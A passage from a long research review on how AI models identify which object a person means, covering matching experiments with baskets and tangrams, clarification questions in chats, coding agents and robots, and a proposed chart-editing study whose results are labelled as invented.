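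4. It scores how closely the shapes correspond and chooses the tangram with the highest score.

TRACE chose the right figure 44.3% of the time, and SigLIP-large, the best of the six image-matching models, did so 43.0% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 points in SigLIP's favour to 11 in TRACE's, so one may still be better than the other. An interval that wide would be expected from about 165 descriptions, far fewer than the 991 that Bingham reports. The comparison included no chat model, and both programs were far less accurate than people.

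The program needed images that fitted the message. With images from a search for a different message, its accuracy fell to 6.1%, no better than guessing. The program doesn't represent a director, a conversation or its own uncertainty, so it treats "the sitting one" in round 5 exactly as it would in round 1. TRACE shows that such a program can still score well above the 8% expected by chance. It doesn't show that the task is simple, because the search engine is itself a large trained system.

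If a better search engine raised TRACE to 80%, TRACE would do as well as people on this test but still couldn't ask a question. An experimenter has to withhold some of the information to find out whether a matcher can get a better description when it needs one.

### Four ways of supplying a description

Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, separated recognizing a description from asking for more in tests of eight models. They took 536 descriptions from the first rounds of 48 human conversations about four sets of pictures: the 2001 dogs, the 2001 baskets, the baskets from the January 2026 study and the 1986 tangrams. Each model acted as the matcher under four protocols.

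- **Full description, no questions.** The matcher receives a person's whole description of one target and has to choose.
- **Full description, questions allowed.** The matcher receives the same description but may ask about it first.
- **Partial description.** The matcher starts with a single uninformative detail from the description and may ask for more.
- **No description.** The matcher has to find the target by asking questions, and the director answers only "yes", "no" or "unclear".

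GPT-5.4 answered the questions in the last three protocols. It saw the target pictures and the full human description, so it had the same information whichever model was asking. GPT-5.4 had also picked out the uninformative details beforehand. Matchers could change earlier choices when questions were allowed, and had to choose after ten turns. The table gives the percentage of targets each model got right. Random guessing would get about 7% right.

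| Matcher | Full, no questions | Full, questions allowed | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.8 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 37.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.0 | 60.0 | 58.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 48.8 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 47.9 | 49.0 | 37.1 | 13.5 |
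| Qwen3-VL 8B | 33.6 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 21.6 |

The people in the original conversations got about 97% right. This figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations with at least 80% correct for the January baskets and 90% for the tangrams, and dropped pairs whose accuracy later fell. Those people could also talk freely, so they weren't working under any of the four protocols.

A model given a full description but no chance to ask questions is in the position of an overhearer, because the description ended when a different matcher was satisfied. It may have had less information than an overhearer. For the dogs and baskets, the researchers had GPT-5.4 extract only the director's descriptive phrases, which would leave out any detail that the matcher supplied and the director only confirmed. Matchers often supplied such details in the 1986 experiment. We therefore can't tell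 how many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors (12.5% of targets) a human reader would also have made. The human overhearers of 1989 missed about 20% in their first round, though with different pictures.

### What the matchers gained by asking

Letting the models ask questions about a full description raised seven of the eight scores, but only by one to four points. The models differed more when they started with a partial description. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost as high starting from one poor detail as from a full description, so it must have recovered most of the missing information. With the 2001 baskets it got every target right, as the students had. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 with full descriptions and no questions, but 17 points lower when they started with a partial description.

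GPT-5.4 Mini asked the fewest questions. It did much better than Qwen3-VL 8B with full descriptions, about as well with partial ones, and worse with none. Asking often isn't enough, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more questions than GPT-5.5 but found fewer targets when there was no description. A useful question divides the remaining pictures, and the matcher has to combine the answer with the information it already has.

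GPT-5.5 did better when it started with a partial description and asked questions than when it got the full description, which is odd if the protocols differ only in how much information they supply. One likely reason is that the full description is in a person's words, whereas GPT-5.4 answers its questions in AI-written wording, and models do better with AI-written descriptions.

The results for tangrams fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 got about 38% of the tangrams right from full human descriptions without questions, and about 55% with no description. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with the descriptions, getting about 89% right, compared with about 39% with no description. I estimated these percentages from the published gaps between models and people.

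Much of GPT-5.5's trouble came from how people describe the figures, since it could evidently tell many of them apart. Its overall averages of 65.8% and 59.7% don't show this.

### Descriptions written by people and by AI

Wang and Rambow repeated the experiment with descriptions that GPT-5.4 wrote from the target pictures. The models generally found more targets with these than with the human descriptions, especially when they were given the full description. They also asked fewer questions about it. The protocols kept roughly the same order of difficulty, and the one with no description was still the hardest.

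This could mean that models share a way of describing things that people don't, or that GPT-5.4 wrote better descriptions. It was told to make each one unambiguous, while the students were talking to a partner who could interrupt. Nobody gave the AI-written descriptions to people, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. In the January basket study, people did slightly better in the first round with GPT-5.2's descriptions than with other people's, so the second explanation is worth testing.

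Which model acted as director made less difference. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered the questions instead of GPT-5.4, average accuracy on the January baskets and the tangrams fell by 1.1 points with a full description and 3.5 points with a partial one. The ranking of the matchers hardly changed. But both directors were models, and people might answer the same questions quite differently.

### More reasoning, with or without questions

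By default, GPT-5.5 reasons at medium effort and GPT-5.4 doesn't reason, so the main table doesn't compare them on equal terms. Wang and Rambow varied the reasoning effort for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini on the tangrams. The table shows the percentage correct with full descriptions.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.4, no questions | GPT-5.4, questions allowed | Mini, no questions | Mini, questions allowed |
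|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 52.4 | 24.4 | 17.3 |
| Medium | 52.4 | 60.7 | 26.2 | 30.4 |
| High | 48.8 | 61.3 | 15.5 | 31.0 |

Reasoning helped only when the models could ask questions, and raising reasoning effort from medium to high added almost nothing. Wang and Rambow suggest that reasoning helps models gather and combine information through conversation. This is plausible for GPT-5.4, since its questions rose from 0.6 to 0.9 per target.

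Asking questions can't explain why GPT-5.4 Mini did better when questions were allowed. At high effort, its average rounds to 0.0 questions per target, or at most eight questions about 168 tangrams, yet it got 26 more tangrams right than when questions weren't allowed. Something else must differ between the two protocols. It may be the reply format, because a matcher that is allowed to ask writes a message to the director before choosing, while one that isn't gives only a number and a confidence score. The instructions also differ. To measure the value of asking, an experimenter should use the same instructions and format in both protocols and change only whether the director answers.

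### Confidence and changes of mind

A matcher can use its confidence to decide when to ask for more information, if that confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. Wang and Rambow had the models report a confidence from 0 to 100 with every choice. Confidence fell when the models started with less information, but accuracy fell further, so they were most overconfident when they started with a partial description or none.

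A common way to summarize such mismatches is the *expected calibration error*. The experimenter sorts the choices into groups by reported confidence and computes:

calibration error = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here *n* is the number of choices in a group and *N* is the total number of choices. Suppose a model makes 60 choices at 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and makes 40 choices at 50% confidence and gets 45% right. Its error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points.

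In this study the measure added little, because it rose as accuracy fell (a rank correlation of −0.96). If every model reports high confidence, the least accurate one automatically has the largest error. Checking whether confidence is lower on wrong choices than on right ones is more useful for deciding when a model should ask a question. A model that reports 95 when it is right and 85 when it is wrong is overconfident, but an experimenter could still have it ask whenever its confidence drops below 90.

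The models rarely revised their choices, and all 49 revisions occurred with a full or partial description. Of these, 26 corrected an error, 5 replaced a right choice with a wrong one, and 18 replaced one wrong choice with another. Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected an error in 13 of its 17 revisions. GPT-5.4 revised six choices without correcting any, and its confidence rose by an average of 11.2 points.

Those 26 corrections are few compared with the roughly 3,500 wrong choices that the eight models left uncorrected in the same two protocols. The matchers had little help noticing their mistakes, since nobody told them whether a choice was right. Their main clue would be a later description that fitted a picture they had already used. To act on it, they would have to reconsider an earlier choice, which people in the original basket and dog conversations were also free to do. An experimenter could test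 this ability directly by giving an ambiguous description early and a clear one for the competing picture a few turns later.

### Yes, no or unclear

All eight models did worst with no description, and Wang and Rambow conclude that the models struggle to find a target through their own questions. But compared with the partial-description protocol, this one both removes the matcher's starting detail and stops the director from answering freely. A matcher with a partial description can ask what the handle looks like and receive a sentence. Without a description, it has to guess at a feature and ask whether the basket has it.

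Yes-or-no questions are enough in principle. Each answer can at best halve the candidates, so a perfect questioner needs at most *k* questions for *n* pictures, where *k* is the smallest whole number for which:

2^*k* ≥ *n*

If each question halves the remaining pictures, finding the right one takes four questions for 12 or 13 pictures and five for 18. The limit of ten turns allows five questions even if it counts both partners' messages. But real questions seldom split the pictures so evenly, and an answer of "unclear" may not rule any out.

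Wrong answers also do more harm here. If the director answers each question correctly 90% of the time, it has only about a 66% chance of answering four in a row correctly. GPT-5.4 gave the answers, and as a matcher it had identified only about half of the tangrams from full descriptions. The director's wrong answers may therefore have caused some of the matchers' failures, for example if it wrongly answered "no" when asked whether a figure looked like a dancer.

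The difficulty also depends on the pictures. In a follow-up, five models tried to pick one photograph from 12 of the same person with different facial expressions, using AI-written descriptions. GPT-5.4 got 53.7% right from a full description without questions, and 52.3% when it had no description and relied on yes-or-no questions. Perhaps such questions work well for identifying expressions, because a mouth is either open or closed. But GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 44.9% to 16.2% on the same photographs.

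Wang and Rambow acknowledge that free answers might lead to different questioning strategies. Two more protocols would separate the causes: one with no description and free answers, and one with a partial description and only "yes", "no" or "unclear" as answers. People should play these versions too, because there are no scores from human pairs for the hardest one.

### Locating a failure

With those additions, an experimenter can work through the protocols in order and see where a matcher's score drops.

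1. **Check the pictures.** Have the model describe every object, then give each description to a fresh session of the same model. If it picks the right objects, it can tell them apart.
2. **Give full human descriptions without questions.** Also give them to people who weren't in the original conversation. If both do badly, the descriptions are inadequate. If only the model does badly, it has trouble understanding how people describe these objects.
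3. **Allow questions, with the same instructions and reply format.** A higher score shows that the model can repair a description that didn't work for it. If the score stays the same, check whether it asked about the targets it got wrong.
4. **Start with a partial description.** If accuracy falls and the model asks little, it isn't acting on the missing information. If accuracy falls although it asks a lot, either its questions are poor or it makes poor use of the answers.
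5. **Remove the description, first with free answers and then with yes-or-no answers.** A fall at the first change shows trouble in starting from nothing. A fall only at the second shows trouble with the restricted answers.
6. **Replay the failed conversations to overhearers.** Give the questions and answers about each missed target to people and ask them to choose. If they find the object, the information was there and the model failed to use it. If they can't, the questions didn't bring out enough, or the director answered them wrongly.

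The published scores roughly show why some models fail. Qwen3-VL 8B got about 35% right whether it started with a full or a partial description, so its main problem is understanding the descriptions, and asking better questions would not be enough to fix it. GPT-5.4 Mini has that problem too, but it also scored 12 points lower with a partial description than with a full one, and it asked the fewest questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro does well until the last protocol, where only the missing versions of step 5 could show whether it asks poor questions or needs fuller answers.

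Step 6 works best with several overhearers for each conversation. One person may miss an object that the answers identify, as the overhearers in 1989 missed figures that the matchers had recognized from the same words.

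## Applying the tests to ordinary instructions

People at work ask an AI to change files, functions, paragraphs and charts. If most of these things have names, experiments that use unnamed baskets and tangrams may overestimate how often an assistant will pick the wrong item.

### Do most things have names?

The name for a kind of thing often doesn't identify a single item. If a slide deck contains 16 line charts, "the line chart" fits them all. Wang and Rambow's results suggest that this ambiguity matters more than whether the kind has a name. They class the dogs in their pictures as nameable, but not the baskets or tangrams. Under its best protocol, GPT-5.5 scored 14 points below people on the dogs, 15 and 18.5 points below on the two sets of baskets, and 40.5 points below on the tangrams. Gemma 4 31B was further behind people on the dogs than on either set of baskets. Tangrams were the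 hardest set for every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. For a folder of similar charts, the basket results are therefore probably a better guide than the tangram results, which may overstate the difficulty.

People also reuse each other's words in everyday conversations. Shi, Sen and Lipani (2023), in *Lexical Entrainment for Conversational Systems*, studied MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which one person books hotels, restaurants and taxis and another plays the assistant. When a customer asked for a "confirmation number", the human assistant used the same phrase, but four automated systems of the time all answered with a "reference number". The customer would still have known which number was meant, so the change did little harm. Changing the name of one of 16 charts could do more harm, because the new name may fit a different chart.

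References will probably cause less trouble at work than in the laboratory. Files and functions usually have names, and users can often click on a thing or paste it into the message instead of describing it. They can also undo most wrong edits.

But people can only undo a mistake they notice. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, letting people see the AI's board cut their acceptance of wrong placements from 78% to 30%, but it also cut their acceptance of correct ones from 79% to 65%. Someone who watches a chart change on the screen is therefore more likely to notice a mistake than someone whose agent edits 40 files in the background. Some actions also can't be undone, like the deletion of Gaubert's unsaved work.

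### What chat logs show

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked at how often people and models check that they understand each other. They compared conversations between people, from MultiWOZ, with two sets of chats between people and OpenAI models, WildChat and Bing Chat. They used GPT-4o-mini to label what each turn did, such as clarifying something or correcting a misunderstanding. Its labels agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on a small sample.

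In the chats with models, users clarified on 6% of their turns and models on 2%. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models. In MultiWOZ, where the assistants were human, customers asked 1.7 times as many as the assistants. Users of the models corrected a misunderstanding on 18% of their turns, compared with 3% for the MultiWOZ customers.

The difference in clarification is weaker evidence than it seems, because the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified on only 2% of their turns. Assistants may clarify less than the people they serve, although booking a table also leaves less to clarify than many chatbot requests do. The models differed much more from the human assistants in how much they said. They gave more than the user had asked for on 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. A long answer can cover several readings of a vague question,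 but if a user asks for an edit and could mean either of two charts, the assistant shouldn't change both.

Early misunderstandings also predicted later ones. At the start of WildChat conversations, 12% of user messages were attempts to deal with a misunderstanding. Right after one such attempt, the chance of another was 30%. In Bing Chat, the figure rose from 8% to 32%. Shaikh and colleagues interpret this as evidence that failures compound. However, difficult requests and demanding users would produce the same pattern even if one failure never caused the next. An experimenter could test whether failures cause later ones by planting a misunderstanding early in a random half of conversations.

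The researchers also built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a program to predict from the request alone whether the user would later have to correct or add something, and kept the cases it predicted correctly with high confidence. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaved as the test required on 96% of requests that needed no question or follow-up, but on only 2% of those that did.

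Newer models have since surpassed these, and the test is debatable. One of its requests is "What causes tailbone pain?", and many people would want an answer to that before being asked a question. Most of the requests leave the task unclear, as when someone pastes code without saying what to do with it. A low score therefore shows that a model rarely takes the initiative, but it doesn't show that the model would choose the wrong chart.

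### When the model supplies the labels

When GPT-4.1 was the Worker in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, it needed an ID number to move a piece. The person couldn't see these numbers, but the model mentioned them in its messages, and some people then began to write instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". They seemed to use IDs more over time when they couldn't see the model's board, although this trend was not statistically reliable.

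People also appeared to adopt the model's descriptions more than it adopted theirs. Most of the phrases people used for the pieces also appeared in the model's messages, while most of the model's phrases did not appear in theirs. Part of this imbalance arises because the model wrote longer and more detailed descriptions, so it was more likely to have used any given phrase. Checking who used each shared phrase first would be a fairer test.

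The IDs support the argument that people will use an exact label if they have one, but people had to remember which piece was ID 16 from one puzzle to the next or ask the model for a list. People also have to remember or look up long file names, which is one reason someone might write "the old chart" even when the chart has a name.

The study also varied whether the person and the model could both see the Worker's progress. Pairs solved more puzzles when both could see it. In earlier experiments, human pairs without a shared view talked more to make up for it. Pairs with GPT-4.1 used about as many words either way, and clarified and corrected less without the shared view. In one exchange, the person asked the AI Helper "is that right?", and the model replied that it couldn't see their progress and gave the next instruction. People may therefore correct an AI less when they can't see its work,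 even though it needs more correction then.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

An instruction in the puzzle usually fits into one message, but people often add details as they go. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split 600 instructions into small pieces and had GPT-4o-mini play a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later says how fast he makes snowballs and how fast they melt.

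Across 15 models, average performance fell from 90% when the whole instruction came at once to 65% when it came in pieces over several messages. When the models received all the pieces together as a list, they did about 95% as well as with the original instruction, so the new wording explains little of the drop. The models tended to guess missing details, give a full answer too early and then rely on it. An assistant that does this when asked about a chart might pick one after the first message and keep to it even when a later detail points to another. But the details that came later in the experiment were mostly facts and requirements, so it didn't measure how well models work out what a person is referring to.

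Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested newer models with simulated users who also changed their minds. A user might ask for a restaurant in New York, change this to Brooklyn and then ask to book a table. After six such changes, GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5% on simple maths problems. On software repairs, it fell from 86% to 80% and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86% to 84%, but there were only 50 repair problems, so these drops amount to three problems and one problem. GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to 0% on the same repairs because it kept using up its allowance of 100 tool calls, which shows that a limit of this kind can make a model look as if it has misunderstood.

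A model may also fail because it never receives the right material. For systems that search documents, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) attributes part of the drop in performance to the search step, which finds different documents when the question arrives in pieces. If an assistant edits the wrong chart, an experimenter should first check whether it had opened the right one.

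### Coding agents with and without a history

Most tests of whether coding agents ask questions omit a requirement rather than make it unclear which thing the user means. The earlier tests reviewed in *ICAE-Bench* (2026) mostly concern small functions or repairs to existing code. *ClarEval* (2026) comes closer to testing reference because it replaces precise terms with vague ones such as "lookup list". However, it instructs the agent to ask rather than guess when something is ambiguous, so a good score shows only that the agent can ask when told to.

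Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, tested whether an assistant can learn what a particular user means. One user might always use "normalize" to mean one of two ways of rescaling data, while the assistant assumes the other. The researchers created simulated users with consistent habits such as this. They gave models a new ambiguous request with no history, with five earlier sessions from other users, or with five from the same user. The table shows the percentage of 300 requests that each model solved in its first reply.

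| Model | No history | Other users' history | Same user's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7 | 34.7 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3 | 15.7 | 17.7 |

GPT-5.5 gained 26.7 points from strangers' sessions and only two more (six requests out of 300) from the right user's. The sessions may mainly have shown it what kind of answer would succeed. Without the middle column, it would seem to have learned a great deal about its users. GLM-5.2 gained 12 points more from the right user's history than from strangers', so it was apparently learning something about that user.

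The comparison may understate how much the models learned about individuals. Each simulated user had two of six kinds of ambiguity, so two users chosen at random share at least one kind about 60% of the time. Another user's history could therefore contain useful examples.

A memory feature doesn't guarantee these gains. With mem0, a system that extracts facts from past sessions and retrieves them later, GLM-5.2 solved 18.7% of requests in its first reply, the same as with no history. Xu and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's score from 31.0% to 44.3% by adding a step in which a model checked whether the earlier sessions settled the ambiguity.

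### Robots that ask which object

A robot asked to pick up an apple has to identify the right one, and it may not be able to reverse a mistake. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) separates uncertainty about the object from uncertainty about the action. If someone says "deal with the cup", it may be obvious which cup they mean but unclear whether the robot should set it upright, move it or throw it away, so asking which cup they mean would not help.

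To ask a useful question, the robot first has to detect that more than one object fits the instruction. *CLUE* (2026) looks for signs of this inside the model, in how strongly each word of the instruction is linked to each part of the image. It assumes that these links spread across several objects when the instruction is ambiguous. Poelitz and colleagues instead examined the beliefs that a model reported about puzzle pieces. When they added look-alikes to the images, the piece the model rated most likely changed on 38% of turns, usually to a look-alike, but the model remained almost as confident. CLUE's assumption could still hold, since a network may contain signs of ambiguity that don't appear in the confidence it reports.

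Asking seems to help when the questions are good. In *CLARA*, Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks targeted questions about how a person wants objects arranged. In experiments and user studies, it was more accurate than another vision-language system. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) argue in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* that a question should also be easy to answer, because a hard one can produce a wrong or uncertain answer and lead to more questions. The robot in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) gathers new views of the scene to inform its questions. An assistant with a folder of charts could likewise open the files before it asks.

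### A proposed experiment with charts

None of these studies records which of several similar work objects a person meant, which one the AI chose, and what they had already said about it. The experiment proposed below would record all three. All its results are invented.

A person and an AI share 16 similar line charts without titles. The person's screen highlights one chart and shows an edit to make, such as thickening the line. The person types an instruction in their own words, and the AI edits a chart. They go through 12 target charts in each of four rounds, in a new order each time, while the other four charts never become targets. With 30 people, this gives:

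30 × 12 × 4 = 1,440 instructions

The edit log shows which chart the AI took the person to mean, so the experimenter doesn't have to infer it from a reply like "Done". The first chart the AI changes counts as its choice. The experimenter scores the edit separately, because thickening the line on the wrong chart is a different mistake from changing the colour on the right one. The person sees the result and can correct it, as they would at work.

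Every edit has to make sense for all 16 charts. If only one chart contained a spelling mistake, "fix the spelling mistake" would reveal the target. The program also reverses all the edits after each round. Otherwise, the person could identify a chart by an earlier edit, as in "the one with the thick line".

A random choice is right one time in 16, or 6.25%. A model that rules out the charts it has already edited can do better. If all its earlier choices were right, its average chance of guessing correctly over the round is:

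(1/16 + 1/15 + … + 1/5) ÷ 12 ≈ 10.8%

Suppose one person in a pair first writes "the line that drops, stays flat for ages and then climbs again" and by round 4 writes only "thicken the bathtub". To find out how much the model relies on the pair's history, the experimenter gives each of the 360 round 4 instructions to three fresh copies of the model. One gets the record of the pair's own first three rounds, another gets a record of similar length from a different pair who edited the same 12 targets, and the third gets no record. All three get the same charts in the same order, and none gets the other round 4 instructions.

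| History given to the model | Correct choices (invented) | Out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's own | 90% | 324 |
| Another pair's | 60% | 216 |
| None | 55% | 198 |

The 55% comes from the words and pictures alone. Many people would recognize "the bathtub" without any history. The additional five points might come from seeing how people generally describe these charts, or from learning which four are never targets.

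The 30-point difference between the first two rows measures how much more the pair's own record helps than a stranger's. It is good evidence that the model uses something specific to the pair's earlier conversation, but we would need the partner-switch test to show that the model treats "the bathtub" as a name agreed with this person.

Some of the difference may also come from the wrong history misleading the model. If the other pair used "the bathtub" for a different chart, their record would point the model to that chart. The experimenter can count how many of the wrong choices match the other pair's names. Some of the difference may also come from the model learning how the person describes charts in general, such as always starting with the right-hand end. Giving the model a record of the same person describing a different set of charts would show how much this helps.

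A small difference wouldn't necessarily be a bad result. A pair who settled on "two peaks" and "flat line" might score 90% with any history or none, because their names are clear to everybody. The experimenter therefore needs to report all three scores, not just the difference.

### Adding hidden charts

The shared charts alone don't test whether the AI allows for what the person can see, so the experimenter adds a folder of drafts that only the AI can open and tells the AI that the person doesn't know about them. The scripted instruction is to thicken the line on the chart with the highest peak. The highest peak of all is in a draft, so the right choice is the shared chart with the highest peak.

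The test needs two controls. In one, the draft has a low peak, which shows whether the AI can find the right chart when nothing competes with it. In the other, the person can open the drafts too, so the draft becomes the right choice, and a model that has only learned to avoid drafts would fail. As with the partition and blocks, questions about what the person can see should be asked in a separate conversation.

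### Putting a price on questions

An AI could get every chart right by asking about every instruction, but few people would want to use it. The experiment therefore needs a cost for questions as well as for mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's best guess is right, and *q* the chance that it will be right after asking. If a wrong edit costs *L* points and a question costs *c*, asking is worthwhile when:

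(*q* − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose asking a question takes off one point and raises the chance of being right to 95%. If the person can undo a wrong edit with a click, the mistake might take off two points, and the AI should ask only when its best guess has less than a 45% chance of being right. If the edit overwrites the only copy, the mistake might take off 50 points, and the AI should ask whenever that chance is below 93%. The fact that users can undo mistakes therefore supports asking fewer questions only in some tasks. A question that is hard to answer lowers *q*, the chance of being right after asking, and raises *c*, the points lost by asking, as Terashima and colleagues' argument implies.

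The experimenter can run both versions, tell the person and the AI how much a mistake matters in each, and see whether the AI asks more questions when mistakes matter more. The AI also has to ask at the right moments. In the puzzle study, GPT-5 asked on 22.3% of the image turns where the original Worker had chosen wrongly and on 11.1% of those where the Worker had chosen correctly, so its questions were at least partly well timed.

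The uncertainty that models report is a poor guide to when they should ask. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that a model that expressed doubt whenever its uncertainty was above its median would flag 57% to 68% of its wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of its correct ones. They also showed people doubts triggered by GPT-4.1's own uncertainty. Adding these doubts to a precise description reduced people's acceptance of wrong placements from 57% to 50%, but also reduced their acceptance of correct ones from 79% to 60%.

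### How the chart experiment could mislead

**File names** can give away the answer. If both partners see "revenue_2019_old.png", the person can type the name, and the AI doesn't have to understand a description. The charts should have random codes that differ between the two screens, and the program should remove these codes from messages. Otherwise, people may start using the codes, as they did with GPT-4.1's piece numbers. The AI may also be able to read the underlying files, so the experimenter has to remove titles and dates from them.

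Simulated users make the experiment cheaper but change what it tests. Laban and colleagues warn that their simulated conversations do not represent real ones. Their users always supplied enough information in the end, so real conversations may go worse, but few real users would reveal only one detail at a time. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests a coding agent that questions a client before building software, also uses a model as the client. This model answers from the complete requirements, and another model checks its replies, whereas a real client may not know the answer. In the chart experiment, a simulated person might also describe charts just as the AI would, making the task much easier. Simulations are useful for finding faults in the program, but the scores should come from tests with people.

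**Lost images** from earlier rounds could make the pair's own history look useless, so the record should include pictures of those rounds, as in the June basket study by Zeng and colleagues. Long conversations can also cause problems for some models. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of how well AI agents use earlier text and images, GPT-5 kept 94% of its correct answers deep into a long conversation, while the open models lost far more. The experimenter can check for this by asking the model, in a separate session, to point to the chart it edited after a particular earlier instruction.

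Telling the AI to be brief makes short names less informative, as the explicit prompt did with the baskets. Telling it to expect nicknames, or to ask whenever it is unsure, causes a similar problem. The instructions should explain the task and any penalties, and let the partners work out how to talk.

**Too few sessions** can hide real differences or produce false ones. The 1,440 instructions come from only 30 people, so the experimenter should calculate the difference between two histories for each person and then average over people. If these differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval with 30 people extends about 7.5 points either side of the average. The invented 30-point difference would be clear, but the five-point difference between another pair's history and none could be due to chance. With five people, the interval would extend about 25 points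 each way, so the true difference could be as small as five points even if the measured one were 30.
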